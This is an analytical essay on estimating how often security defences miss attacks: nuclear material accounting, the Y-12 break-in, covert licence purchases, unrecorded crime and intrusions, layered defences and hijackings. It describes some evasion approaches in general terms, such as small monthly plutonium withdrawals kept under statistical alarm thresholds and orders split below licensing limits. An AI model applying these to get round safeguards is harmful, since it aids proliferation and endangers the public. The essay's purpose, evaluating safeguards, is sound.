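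The 2022 glossary still gives 20%, 50% and 90% as the common sampling levels. State-level planning allows the IAEA to use different levels for similar facilities in different countries. If it has concluded that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, it may check some facilities less than the old criteria required. The plans are internal, so outsiders can't tell how often inspectors aim for 90% and how often for 20%.

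Inspectors who spend less time on a well-understood reactor have more time to investigate suspicious sites. But they may check a state less because they have found nothing wrong, which makes them less likely to find anything wrong later. NPEC's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* warned the IAEA against pursuing an earlier version of this approach at the expense of basic accounting at declared plants.

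### Measurement error at large plutonium plants

Inspectors can count cans, but they can't count plutonium dissolved in acid. At a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, they compare the amount that should be there with the amount that is. The difference is called *material unaccounted for* (MUF):

MUF = (starting stock + additions) − (removals + final stock)

If a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, adds 8,000 kg, ships out 7,950 kg and ends with 330 kg, its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 20 kg. That could be a diversion of two and a half significant quantities, or it could be measurement error, since every one of these figures comes from weighing, sampling and chemical analysis.

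The IAEA's standard for the measurement uncertainty of a plutonium reprocessing plant is 1% (one standard deviation). For a plant that separates 8,000 kg a year, roughly the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, 1% is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

Inspectors also have to avoid accusing honest operators, and the IAEA generally keeps the false-alarm probability at about 1%. If errors follow a bell curve, inspectors can then raise the alarm only when MUF exceeds 2.33 standard deviations, or 186 kg. The consequences for detection are severe:

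| Plutonium taken over a year | Significant quantities | Chance that the annual balance raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 1.3% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 9% |
| 186 kg | 23 | 50% |
| 289 kg | 36 | 90% |

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed the difficulty of safeguarding such plants in 1990. NPEC calls his paper seminal and says it starkly describes the technical and political obstacles. The table uses the IAEA's current values, not Miller's, but the difficulty is the same. Measurement errors at a large plant can be big enough to hide the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium.

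Calculating the balance every month would help against a sudden theft. A month's output is about 667 kg, so a 1% measurement uncertainty is 6.7 kg, and taking 8 kg in one month would raise an alarm 13% of the time. A state could make each month's loss harder to detect by taking 0.67 kg a month for a year. Twelve tests a year would also give a plant with no missing material an 11% chance of at least one false alarm. Statisticians can look for a trend across the months, but repeating the measurement doesn't remove the error if an instrument always reads slightly high.

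The 1% standard dates from the 1970s, and a modern plant may do better. If it achieved 0.3%, the standard deviation would still be 24 kg, and the annual balance would detect an 8 kg loss only about 2% of the time.

Besides evading the accounting, a state taking plutonium from a large plant would have to get it past cameras, seals and radiation monitors, and inspectors may be present continuously. These safeguards could make the overall chance of detection much higher than the table suggests, but it is difficult to establish how much higher without staging diversions.

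### Where states have cheated

According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, traditional safeguards were meant to detect only one route to a bomb, which was diverting material from declared sites. Most of the best-known violators used undeclared sites.

| State | What it concealed | Type of site | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, until 1991 | Uranium enrichment for a bomb | Mostly undeclared | Inspections after the Gulf War |
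| North Korea, 1992 | How much plutonium it had separated | Declared | IAEA analysis of samples |
| Iran, until 2002 | An enrichment plant at Natanz | Undeclared | An Iranian opposition group |
| Libya, until 2003 | Centrifuges and a bomb design | Undeclared | Western intelligence and Libya's own admission |
| Syria, until 2007 | A building that was very likely a reactor | Undeclared | Foreign intelligence, before Israel bombed it |

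In Iraq, inspectors regularly visited the declared nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and found no diversion, while the government built enrichment equipment elsewhere. The sampling formula could not help inspectors find this equipment, because a random sample cannot include sites that are missing from the list it is drawn from.

Iraq was also prepared to cheat at a declared site. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel under safeguards, hoping to finish between inspections, but the Gulf War interrupted the work. The plan is good evidence that a determined state will look for gaps in the inspection timetable, though it doesn't show whether inspectors would have caught Iraq in time.

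In North Korea, safeguards worked at a declared site. The IAEA's samples contradicted the government's account of how much plutonium it had made. Despite this detection, other governments failed to stop North Korea, which refused the additional inspections that the agency demanded, expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The discoveries of the early 1990s led the IAEA to widen its search. States that adopt its voluntary Additional Protocol, introduced in 1997, must provide more information and let inspectors into more places, where they can, for example, wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear work. In 1999 the agency concluded for the first time that a state had no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

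Something other than safeguards first exposed each of the four hidden programmes in the table. A system that found half of all such programmes would miss four in a row only 6% of the time, so the old system probably found fewer than half. But none of the four states was applying the Additional Protocol at the time, so the cases are weak evidence about how well inspectors would do in a state that applies it.

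### Iran since June 2025

Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. According to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026), inspectors have not been able to check that stockpile since. The stockpile contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA's guidelines call for checking such material every month, so by mid-November 2026 inspectors had missed about seventeen checks.

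Inspectors also have yet to see an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared just before the attacks. Their first visit was due on the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, and is "increasingly concerned" about it.

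American and Israeli forces struck Iran again in February 2026. Iran says talks on monitoring can't proceed while the United States threatens further attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities, and it also worries that information given to inspectors could leak. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reject this position and accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a November meeting of the IAEA's board (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

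Losing access is different from missing a diversion, because inspectors know that they can't check whether anyone has moved the uranium, and have told other governments so. That warning is useful, but it doesn't reveal where the material is, and a 90% sampling plan is useless for a store that inspectors can't enter. If they return, they may also struggle to tell whether someone took missing uranium or the bombing buried or scattered it.

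### Why a modest chance of detection may be enough

The main argument for safeguards is that they need to deter states, not catch every diversion. The IAEA lists deterrence as an objective but accepts that nobody can really measure it.

Suppose a state would gain G from a successful diversion and lose L if inspectors caught it. With a detection probability of p, diversion is a bad bet when

p > G / (G + L)

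If the penalty for getting caught is as large as the state's gain from the material, any detection probability above 50% is enough to deter it. The penalty has to be more than four times the gain at the IAEA's low detection probability of 20%, but only slightly more than a ninth of the gain at 90%.

States also make few attempts. A thousand attempts is a reasonable benchmark for a capability that millions of people hold, but safeguards cover only about 190 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. A 95% chance of catching all of ten attempts requires a miss rate of 0.5%. The lowest miss rate the IAEA plans for is 10%, which is 20 times higher and would give a 35% chance of catching all ten. But a state that wants an arsenal may have to divert material repeatedly. At a detection probability of 50%, it would have only a 3%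 chance of completing five independent diversions undetected.

The record supports this defence reasonably well. Few states are known to have tried to take a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared site, and violators' preference for hidden sites suggests that inspections made declared ones unattractive. Hidden plants are slow and expensive to build, which gives intelligence agencies time to find them. However, many states probably never wanted a bomb, so safeguards can't be the only reason violations are rare.

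Deterrence also depends on a penalty that the IAEA doesn't control. North Korea's leaders kept their weapons after the inspectors caught them, which may have taught other governments that the penalty, L, is smaller than it looks. The calculation also assumes an opponent who has something to lose and can be found and punished, so it works less well for an unidentified thief.

### The break-in at Y-12

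The Y-12 complex in Tennessee stores much of America's highly enriched uranium and had a reputation as one of the country's most secure sites. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012. That July, an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists broke in, according to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a campaign group. They cut through three fences, reached the building where the uranium is stored, and hammered on its wall.

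The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes how the sensors worked but the people and equipment that should have responded to them failed to do so. A fixed camera covering that part of the fence had been out of order for about six months. An officer pointed a movable camera at the area but didn't notice the intruders it showed. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard the hammering took it for maintenance work.

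POGO says the first guard drove up 20 minutes after the break-in. He noticed the activists only when they walked over to surrender. He stayed in the car for a while, answering a phone call from a supervisor, and later let them take things out of their backpacks.

At Y-12, sensors, cameras and guards depended on one another rather than acting as separate layers, because an alarm stops an intruder only if an operator believes it and a guard arrives in time. If sensors work 99% of the time, and operators and guards each do their part 80% of the time, the whole system works only 63% of the time. Perfect sensors would raise that to 64%.

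POGO says false alarms had been routine, and one senior official told the inspector general that they may have made the guards complacent. Managers had let a backlog of broken equipment grow because officers could check in person whenever a camera failed. The security contractor had also cut patrols to save money.

Official assessments gave little warning. The site's good ratings were based largely on its contractors' reports about themselves. Two months before the break-in, a federal review had found that the systems had a high probability of detecting intruders. The inspector general didn't dispute this but pointed out that the review had covered only the alarms.

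The activists never got inside the building, so the break-in doesn't show that they could have stolen uranium. Armed thieves would have faced thick walls and, after the lockdown, a much larger force. But they would have had a head start that the site's planners had not intended.

### Mock attacks and covert purchases

American nuclear sites test their guards in *force-on-force* exercises, in which mock attackers try to reach a target. These tests had begun by the end of the 1970s, according to *Beyond Crises*, a history of nuclear security (Bunn, 2012).

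In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's exercises in the 1990s, mock attackers exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half of the power plants they tested, even though the plants had months of notice. Plants did much better in later exercises, but even a failure rate of one in twenty would be 1,000 times the yardstick. These exercises mostly test whether guards can prevent sabotage of a reactor, which is a different task from preventing theft.

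Staff have sometimes learned details of the tests in advance, as has also happened at airport checkpoints. Before an exercise at Y-12 in 2003, two guards saw computer simulations of the planned attacks. Test materials also leaked in the inspection that followed the 2012 break-in, and the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) investigated how this happened.

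In an investigation published in 2007, GAO's undercover investigators tried buying radioactive material, which is easier than stealing it. They set up a fake company and got a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within 28 days. They then altered the licence to remove its limit on quantity, and suppliers agreed to sell them industrial gauges containing radioactive sources. These sources couldn't make a nuclear explosion, but someone could use them in a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material.

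In a second round, published in 2016, three fake companies applied for licences. Regulators rejected two and licensed the third. One licence granted in three attempts is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%, so the result shows that the controls could fail but not how often. In 2022 GAO reported that its investigators had bypassed the regulator by forging licences, which they used to buy material from two suppliers.

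Regulators applied stricter controls to quantities above a threshold, so in the later rounds the investigators placed several smaller orders that together would have amounted to a more dangerous quantity. A state that takes 0.67 kg of plutonium a month uses the same method.

### What seizures say about thefts that nobody noticed

An employee at the Luch research centre near Moscow stole about 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium over five months in 1992, according to Potter and Sokova (2002). He took it in small amounts that the centre counted as normal processing losses. The centre didn't notice the theft, and police found the uranium by chance.

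Bunn counts about 20 well-documented cases of theft or smuggling of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, none involving an assembled weapon. In the 1960s, hundreds of kilograms of uranium also seemed to be missing from a company in Apollo, Pennsylvania. The accounts revealed the shortage but were too poor to show whether it was a theft. Bunn thinks senior managers probably stole the uranium for Israel, but doubts anyone will ever know for sure.

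A broader record, the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, contains 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Only 14% involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium, and many of the others involved lost industrial radioactive sources or contaminated scrap metal. The agency considers 359 of the incidents likely to be connected with trafficking or malicious use.

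By the end of 2018, only twelve of the incidents connected with trafficking had involved highly enriched uranium and only two had involved plutonium, according to the IAEA (2019). These are the most worrying cases. Most involved only grams, but some of the seized material appeared to be a sample from a larger stock.

Three of the seizures appear to be related. Police found highly enriched uranium in identical packaging in Bulgaria in 1999, in Paris in 2001 and later in Moldova, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2015). American officials suspect it came from Russia, which hasn't acknowledged that any is missing. Bunn reports that the smugglers in Moldova had 4.4 grams and claimed they could supply nine kilograms for $31 million. Smugglers have a reason to exaggerate, but the matching packages make it more plausible that the seized uranium came from a common stock.

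When police seize material that no site has reported missing, either the site failed to notice the theft or its government kept quiet. Records can be wrong for a long time. The American government had lent out 45 pounds (about 20 kg) of highly enriched uranium and a pound or more of plutonium from its military stocks. Until 2004, its accounts listed this material as in storage, although it was missing. The Center for Public Integrity, which reports this from a government audit, doesn't say that anyone stole it. But an inventory with an error of 20 kg couldn't have revealed a smaller theft.

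Seizures give only a minimum for the number of thefts, and nobody knows how many illegal sales succeeded. States report to the IAEA's database voluntarily, and only 34 of the 145 participants reported an incident in 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). They reported 236 incidents that year, up from 147 in 2024, but the IAEA attributes the increase to late reports of earlier incidents.

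The last seizure of a kilogram or more of potentially weapons-usable material was in 1994. Better security may have ended thefts on that scale, or thieves may have stopped getting caught, and the database would look the same in either case.

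## Estimating the successful attacks that nobody recorded

The nuclear thefts that police know about are mostly ones that went wrong for the thief. Other security records are also skewed towards failed attacks, because these often lead to an arrest, a seizure or a blocked file, while a perfect evasion leaves no trace. Criminologists call the unrecorded crimes the *dark figure*. Researchers can sometimes estimate it indirectly, as they did by infiltrating the Storm botnet and by subtracting cocaine seizures from production. They can also survey victims, check people at random, search old data or compare incomplete lists. All of these methods work less well the better the attackers hide.

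### Why detection rates come out too high

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts to break into a company's network. The defence stops 600, so its true detection rate is 60%. If the company later discovers only 100 of the 400 successful break-ins, it knows of 700 attempts and calculates a detection rate of 86%. If attackers get better at hiding their break-ins and the company discovers only 20 of them, the calculated rate rises to 97%, although the defence stops no more attacks.

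In general, if a defence stops S attempts and misses K that become known and U that don't, the two rates are

calculated rate = S / (S + K)

true rate = S / (S + K + U)

The calculated rate is too high whenever U is above zero. This error matters most for very good defences. One known success in 20,000 attempts is a miss rate of 0.005%, which just meets the yardstick. One unknown success would double that miss rate, and ten would multiply it by eleven.

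### Asking the victims

Interviewers for the Crime Survey for England and Wales ask people aged 16 and over about crimes they suffered in the past year, whether or not they told the police. From the answers, the Office for National Statistics estimates there were 4.5 million frauds in the year to June 2026. Report Fraud, the national reporting service, received 348,944 reports directly, about one for every 13 frauds.

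Somebody, usually a bank, must have known about many of the other frauds. The ONS estimates that there were 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025. About 3 million of them involved a loss, and victims got all their money back in 2.1 million of those. Banks' records are much closer to the survey estimates. UK Finance's members counted 3.2 million cases of remote purchase fraud in 2025, while the latest survey estimate for bank and credit account fraud is 2.8 million. This is only a rough check, because the two figures cover different areas and define a case differently, but the number of frauds that count as unrecorded clearly depends on whose records one uses.

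Reports can also rise without an increase in crime. UK Finance passed about 1 million reports to Report Fraud in the year to June 2026, up 79%, mainly because its members participated more actively. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales* gives a similar explanation for an increase between 2022 and 2024. Changes in reporting don't affect the survey, which shows fraud rising by 11% in the latest year.

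The survey leaves out businesses and people living in care homes, student halls and prisons. Only 48% of those approached took part in the year to March 2026, though the ONS found that the low response did little harm to the estimates. More seriously, victims can report only what they have noticed, so someone whose fake investment still seems to be growing will not report it to the interviewer as fraud.

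Surveys also count rare crimes poorly. The Crime Survey finds so few robbery victims that the ONS prefers police figures for robbery. The ONS also prefers police figures for homicide, because the victims can't be interviewed.

### How a few answers can inflate a survey

Surveys can also overestimate how much crime goes unrecorded. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) showed that a few answers are enough to cause this. If a researcher surveys 1,000 people to estimate losses in a population of 200 million, each respondent represents 200,000 people. One person who claims to have lost $50,000 therefore adds $10 billion to the estimated total.

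Real surveys have come close to making errors this large. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission asked about 5,000 people about identity theft and estimated losses of $15.6 billion. It excluded two answers, including a claimed loss of $999,999 from "theft of intellectual property". Keeping both would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate. The commission's estimates for 2004 and 2008 were $47 billion and $54 billion, so either losses fell by two thirds and recovered within four years or the estimates were mostly noise.

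Exaggerated and understated losses in a survey don't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero but there is no limit to how much a person can claim. Victims may also be more willing to take part. If half of all victims answer a survey but only a tenth of other people do, the survey will overstate a rare crime about fivefold.

Invented answers are a bigger problem for rarer crimes. If an attack affects one person in 10,000 and one respondent in 1,000 makes one up, false reports will outnumber true ones by ten to one, whatever the sample size.

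Florêncio and Herley conclude that "no faith whatever" can be placed in the cybercrime surveys they examined. That is fair for estimates of total losses, but the Crime Survey's count of frauds is much more reliable. One respondent can add billions to an estimate of losses but only a few incidents to a count. Fraud is also common, at about nine incidents per 100 adults a year, so a few invented incidents make little difference.

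Some people who publish large estimates also profit from them. Security vendors sell more when customers are frightened, and Florêncio and Herley quote earlier researchers who complained that vendors and police forces have a vested interest in over- or under-reporting. Around 2009, a Cisco employee put the proceeds of cybercrime at $560 million, while AT&T's chief security officer put them at about $1 trillion, nearly 1,800 times as much. The two may have defined cybercrime differently, but the range is too wide to be useful even if they did.

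### Checking people at random

Customs officers and tax inspectors mostly check people they already suspect, which tells them little about everyone else. Checking a random sample of the rest can show roughly how many offenders they miss. Suppose a million travellers arrive at an airport and officers catch 5,000 with banned goods. Other officers then search a random sample of those who got through and find banned goods on 0.5% of them. That implies about 5,000 undetected smugglers and a detection rate of about 50%.

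Australian officials use "leakage surveys" of this kind to estimate how many travellers go undetected, and the Inspector-General of Biosecurity has compared those estimates with the number caught. Australia's national auditor, the ANAO, reports that an estimated 38,200 air travellers brought in undetected high-risk material, such as food or plants that might carry pests, in the first nine months of 2019–20.

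Published results don't always give a detection rate. *The Border Space* (2024), a newsletter from New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries, reports that 98.77% of arriving air passengers complied with biosecurity rules in 2023/24. That is a share of all passengers, like the share of card spending that is free of fraud, so it doesn't show what share of rule-breakers were caught.

Random checks also have to stay random. GAO's *Customs and INS* (2001) found that American inspectors did not always follow the rules for choosing their samples. An inspector who swaps a randomly chosen car for a more suspicious one turns the sample back into a targeted search. Estimating rare violations also requires large samples, as the 3/n rule implies.

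Even a perfectly random sample undercounts violations if inspectors fail to recognise some of them. The best evidence comes from American tax audits, which *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) compared with other records. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited 105,167 randomly chosen taxpayers for the years 2006 to 2013 and found that 4% of true income had gone unreported. The official estimate is 11%, because the IRS adds an allowance for what its auditors missed. If that estimate is right, the auditors found little more than a third of the unreported income.

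The auditors did especially badly with hidden foreign bank accounts. After 2008, a crackdown led thousands of Americans to disclose such accounts, and 187 people in one group of them had already been randomly audited. Auditors had flagged fewer than five of the 187 for failing to report foreign accounts. Many of those audits had not looked for foreign accounts, but even among the 41 people whose auditors were supposed to check, fewer than five were flagged.

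These small samples probably understate the auditors' success, since anyone an audit had already caught would have had less left to disclose. However, the full set of random audits also found very little offshore evasion, while nearly 7% of the richest 0.01% of taxpayers later appeared on the researchers' lists of likely evaders.

Among those very rich taxpayers, targeted audits were better than random ones at finding unpaid tax. The IRS ran targeted audits on about 17% of them each year and found unpaid tax equal to at least 1.2% of what the whole group owed. The random audits implied that the group had underpaid by less than 0.05%. Random audits followed standard procedures, which worked well on a plumber's unreported cash but not on shell companies and trusts. Some targeted audits used specialists.

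Tax authorities try to correct for what their audits miss. HMRC, the British authority, does this by multiplying its audit results (*Non-detection multipliers for measuring tax gaps*, 2020). The IRS bases its correction partly on differences in how much individual auditors find. Comparing auditors can show what an average one overlooks, but it can't detect anything they all overlook.

The British samples can be very small. TaxWatch's *Not just vape shops* points out that the estimate of corporation tax unpaid by small businesses, over £17 billion, rests on 337 audits in a population of about 5.1 million, or roughly one business in 15,000. The estimates also arrive late. According to Tax Policy Associates' *Cash is our preferred method of payment* (2026), HMRC revised its figures for all five years from 2018/19 to 2022/23 upwards as the random audits came in.

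Most of what these audits measure isn't deliberate, either. HMRC attributes 35% of unpaid tax to carelessness and 12% to evasion. A correction that works for careless taxpayers may be far too small for those who deliberately hide what they owe.

### Searching old data for attacks

Investigators can sometimes find an attack years later if somebody kept the right data. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) used such data to find *zero-day* attacks, which exploit software flaws that nobody has publicly disclosed. Antivirus software has difficulty recognising these attacks because its vendor doesn't know about the flaw.

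Symantec, an antivirus vendor, had kept a history of the programs downloaded by 11 million computers, including programs that no one yet knew to be malicious. The researchers identified malicious files that exploited flaws that had since become public, then looked up when each file first appeared in the history. If a file appeared before the flaw was disclosed, attackers had been using the flaw in secret.

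The search found 18 such flaws, 11 of which were not previously known to have been used in zero-day attacks. Attackers had used the flaws for an average of 312 days before disclosure, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. Some attacks may have started before the download history did, so the true average was probably longer.

Most of these attacks were small, which helps explain why nobody noticed them. Fifteen of the 18 flaws each affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers before disclosure. Afterwards, other criminals copied the attacks, and the total rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. Someone counting attacks would therefore have seen mainly the copies, which were more numerous and the only ones antivirus software could recognise.

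Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives more recent figures for how long intruders went unnoticed. They cover the break-ins that Mandiant, a Google company, investigated in 2025.

| Type of intrusion | Time before anyone noticed |
|---|---|
| All cases | 14 days (median) |
| Espionage | 122 days (median) |
| North Koreans working in IT jobs under false identities | 122 days (median) |
| Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden "backdoor" program | 393 days (average) |

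The median stay across all cases was 11 days in 2024. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, suggests that the rise occurred because attackers got better at evading defences. But it could also have occurred because investigators got better at finding old intrusions, each of which adds a long stay to the data. Intrusions that nobody has found don't appear at all, so the typical stay is longer than these figures, but we can't tell by how much.

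Finding past attacks also requires old data. Many organisations delete their activity logs after 90 days, so an investigator who finds a 393-day-old intrusion can't tell how it began or what the intruder took in the first ten months. Attackers who use BRICKSTORM make this harder by hiding in network equipment that often can't run security software. And Bilge and Dumitras's approach works only for flaws that eventually become public, because researchers can't search for attacks on a flaw that only attackers know about.

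### Comparing two incomplete lists

*Capture–recapture* can estimate how many intrusions two teams of investigators have both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and count how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose one team finds 200 intrusions, another finds 150, and 30 are on both lists. The first team found 30 of the second team's 150, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all intrusions, its 200 must be a fifth of the total, which is therefore 1,000. As a formula:

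total = (first list × second list) / overlap = (200 × 150) / 30 = 1,000

Together the teams found 320 different intrusions (200 + 150 − 30), so both missed an estimated 680 others. With an overlap of only 30, chance alone gives the total a 95% interval of roughly 700 to 1,260.

The more serious uncertainty comes from assuming that the teams search independently and that every intrusion is equally easy to find. In each case in the table, the true total is 1,000 and the teams find the expected number of intrusions.

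| What the teams can find | Found by each | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all intrusions | 200 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Half of 200 easy ones and 5% of 800 hard ones | 140 | 52 | 377 |
| Half of 200 easy ones and none of 800 hard ones | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| 36% of the half they specialise in and 4% of the other half | 200 | 14 | About 2,800 |

When both teams find the same easy cases, the overlap is large and the estimate is too low. If neither team can see the hard cases, the method counts the easy ones correctly but leaves out the 800 hard ones. Teams with different specialities rarely find the same cases, so the estimate is too high. A third team's list can help reveal these patterns, but intrusions that every team would miss remain uncounted however many lists are added.

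The zero-day study happens to provide real numbers. Bilge and Dumitras found 18 flaws by computer, Symantec's analysts had listed 31 for the same years, and seven were on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 80, of which the two lists together contain 42. That leaves about 38 that neither found. (The analysts' yearly counts, as the paper gives them, add up to 43 rather than 31, which would raise the total to about 111.)

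This estimate is probably biased in both directions. The computer search couldn't detect attacks through web pages and missed many malicious files that changed their form with each copy, whereas the analysts could find both. That would make the overlap between the two lists too small and the estimate too high. But neither list could include a flaw that had never come to light, which would make the estimate too low. The second error is more worrying because the data put no upper limit on its size.

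### Loud and silent successes

The dark figure matters much less when a successful attack is obvious, as a bombing in a city is. The police homicide figures for England and Wales include the 52 victims of the London bombings in 2005 and the 22 victims of the Manchester Arena bombing in 2017. They also include 173 victims of Harold Shipman, a doctor who killed his patients over many years. Those murders appear in the figures for 2003, about five years after the last one, because the deaths had seemed natural.

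Computer intrusions divide in the same way. Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files and demand payment, so they have to make themselves known, while spies copy files and try to stay undetected. In 44% of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated, the victim first learned of the attack from the attackers.

When a successful attack is hard to miss, as a bombing is, the unrecorded cases are more likely to be failed attempts. Suppose the police know of two bombings and 18 plots that security stopped, a miss rate of 10%. If another 20 attackers turned back at a checkpoint without anyone noticing, the true miss rate was 5%. Records of such attacks can therefore understate how well a defence works, whereas records of espionage and theft almost always overstate it.

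Some attacks that everyone would notice begin with a theft or intrusion that can go undetected. A nuclear explosion would be impossible to miss, but the theft of uranium might go unnoticed, as one did at the Luch research centre. An intruder can also sit inside a power company's network for months before switching anything off. The fact that terrorists have never caused a nuclear explosion is good evidence that none has built and set off a bomb, but weak evidence about how much stolen material is in circulation.

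## Defences that have come close to perfect, and why

There has been no confirmed theft of an assembled nuclear weapon. Hijackers seize at most a handful of airliners a year, counterfeit euro notes are rare, and modern encryption has withstood more attempts to break it than any other defence. Records this good can result from a strong defence or from a shortage of serious attackers. For weapons and airliners, the evidence mostly suggests a shortage of attackers. Encryption is the most likely of these to owe its record to being strong, though AI models found weaknesses in some of it in 2026.

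### Nuclear weapons in military custody

Bunn's list of about 20 well-documented thefts and smuggling cases includes no assembled nuclear weapons. The record for weapons is more trustworthy than the one for nuclear material, because each weapon has a serial number and nobody can take it a few grams at a time. The next proper count should reveal a theft, unless the government concealed it.

The number of attempts is unknown. Even if ten serious attempts had all failed, the true miss rate could be as high as 26%, so a clean record is weak evidence of a strong defence unless many people have tried to defeat it.

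The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) describes a mistake that provides better evidence. In August 2007 the US Air Force was flying cruise missiles from Minot, North Dakota, to Barksdale, Louisiana, after removing their nuclear warheads. The missiles were carried on racks called pylons, six to a rack. Staff at Minot changed which pylon to send, but the crews' daily paperwork still listed the original one, and nobody had removed the warheads from its missiles. Armed and unarmed missiles look the same from outside, and Minot kept both in the same building.

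A B-52 bomber carried six nuclear warheads 1,400 miles across the country after four groups failed to check its missiles properly. The crew that opened the building should have checked what each missile contained, and the convoy crew, the aircraft's crew chief and the aircrew should each have checked again. UPI's *Lack of focus on U.S. nukes 'extreme'* (2008) quotes Senator Carl Levin as saying that nobody missed the warheads for over 36 hours. A convoy crew at Barksdale eventually found them by following the procedure.

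The incident shows that every check on a weapon's whereabouts at a base could fail at once. It doesn't give a miss rate for theft, because the warheads never left military hands and a thief would also have had to get past guards. In another lapse, the American military mistakenly sent missile components to Taiwan in 2006, according to the Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management. With checks this weak, a shortage of thieves probably explains at least as much of the clean record as the strength of the defence does.

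### Layers that fail together

If four independent checks each miss 10% of errors, only one error in 10,000 gets past them all. The checks at Minot weren't independent. All four groups believed the missiles were unarmed, and they had similar bad habits. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes, but to save time the convoy crew was already hitching up the trailer during the check. Some crews didn't think an instruction to "verify" the payload meant looking at it.

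Other safeguards had weakened over the years. Minot had once marked unarmed missiles with orange cones and several placards, but by 2007 it used a single sheet of paper, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. The Air Force had also stopped requiring a signed handover by serial number for bomber weapons, though it kept the practice for warheads on long-range missiles. Inspectors should have noticed these changes, but they were checking less than before. Larry Welch, the retired general who led the Defense Science Board's investigation, told senators that the scope of inspections had become "too thin", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*.

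A simple formula shows how much a shared fault matters. Suppose a defence has k layers, each with miss rate m, and a fault defeats all of them in a share s of attempts. The rest of the time, the layers are independent. The total miss rate is

s + (1 − s) × m^k

The table uses a miss rate of 10% for each layer.

| Layers | Total miss rate if independent | Total miss rate with a 2% shared fault |
|---|---|---|
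| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% |

Five independent layers would meet the yardstick of 0.005%. With the shared fault, no number of layers could bring the total below 2%. A defender with three layers would gain little from a fourth, but halving the shared fault would cut the total from 2.1% to 1.1%.

Testing each layer separately doesn't reveal a shared fault. A tester would measure a miss rate of 11.8% for each of the three layers and multiply these to get 0.16% for the whole defence, but the true figure is 13 times higher. To find a shared fault that occurs only once in fifty attempts, testers have to send many attacks through the whole defence.

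### Airliner hijackings

There were 305 hijackings worldwide between 1968 and 1972, according to Our World in Data's *Airline hijackings were once common but are very rare today*. Most hijackers wanted money or a flight to a place like Cuba, and few people died. The table gives averages calculated from the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Figure 3 Worldwide Civil Aviation Hijackings* (2011).

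| Period | American airliners hijacked per year | Foreign airliners hijacked per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–1972 | 25 | 36 |
| 1973–1991 | 6 | 18 |
| 1992–2000 | 0 | 15 |
| 2001 | 4 | 3 |

(Counts differ between sources. Our World in Data gives 11 hijackings for 2001, not seven.)

The United States began screening all passengers in January 1973. Hijackings of American airliners fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973, while those of foreign airliners fell only from 30 to 20. This is good evidence that American measures worked, but screening may not explain the whole drop, because Cuba agreed in February 1973 to prosecute hijackers or send them back. There were also 21 hijackings of American airliners in 1980 despite screening, so the total probably depended heavily on how many people wanted to hijack a plane.

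From 1992 to 2000, nobody hijacked an American airliner, while hijackers seized 139 foreign ones. That record was probably due more to a lack of attempts than to good screening. Screeners had missed 20% of test weapons in the FAA's earlier tests, and on September 11, 2001, hijackers took control of the plane in all four known attempts.

Hijackings have since become rarer everywhere. There have been five or fewer a year since 2009, and none in 2015, 2017, 2020 or 2022, according to Aviation Safety Network figures in Recommend's *In 2023 airline hijackings are more fiction than fact* (2023). Airlines made nearly 34 million flights in 2024, about as many as in 2019, according to Airbus' *Aviation safety trends show need for continued vigilance* (2025). Five hijackings in a year with that many flights would be one in about 7 million flights, though this doesn't measure how often hijacking attempts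 succeed.

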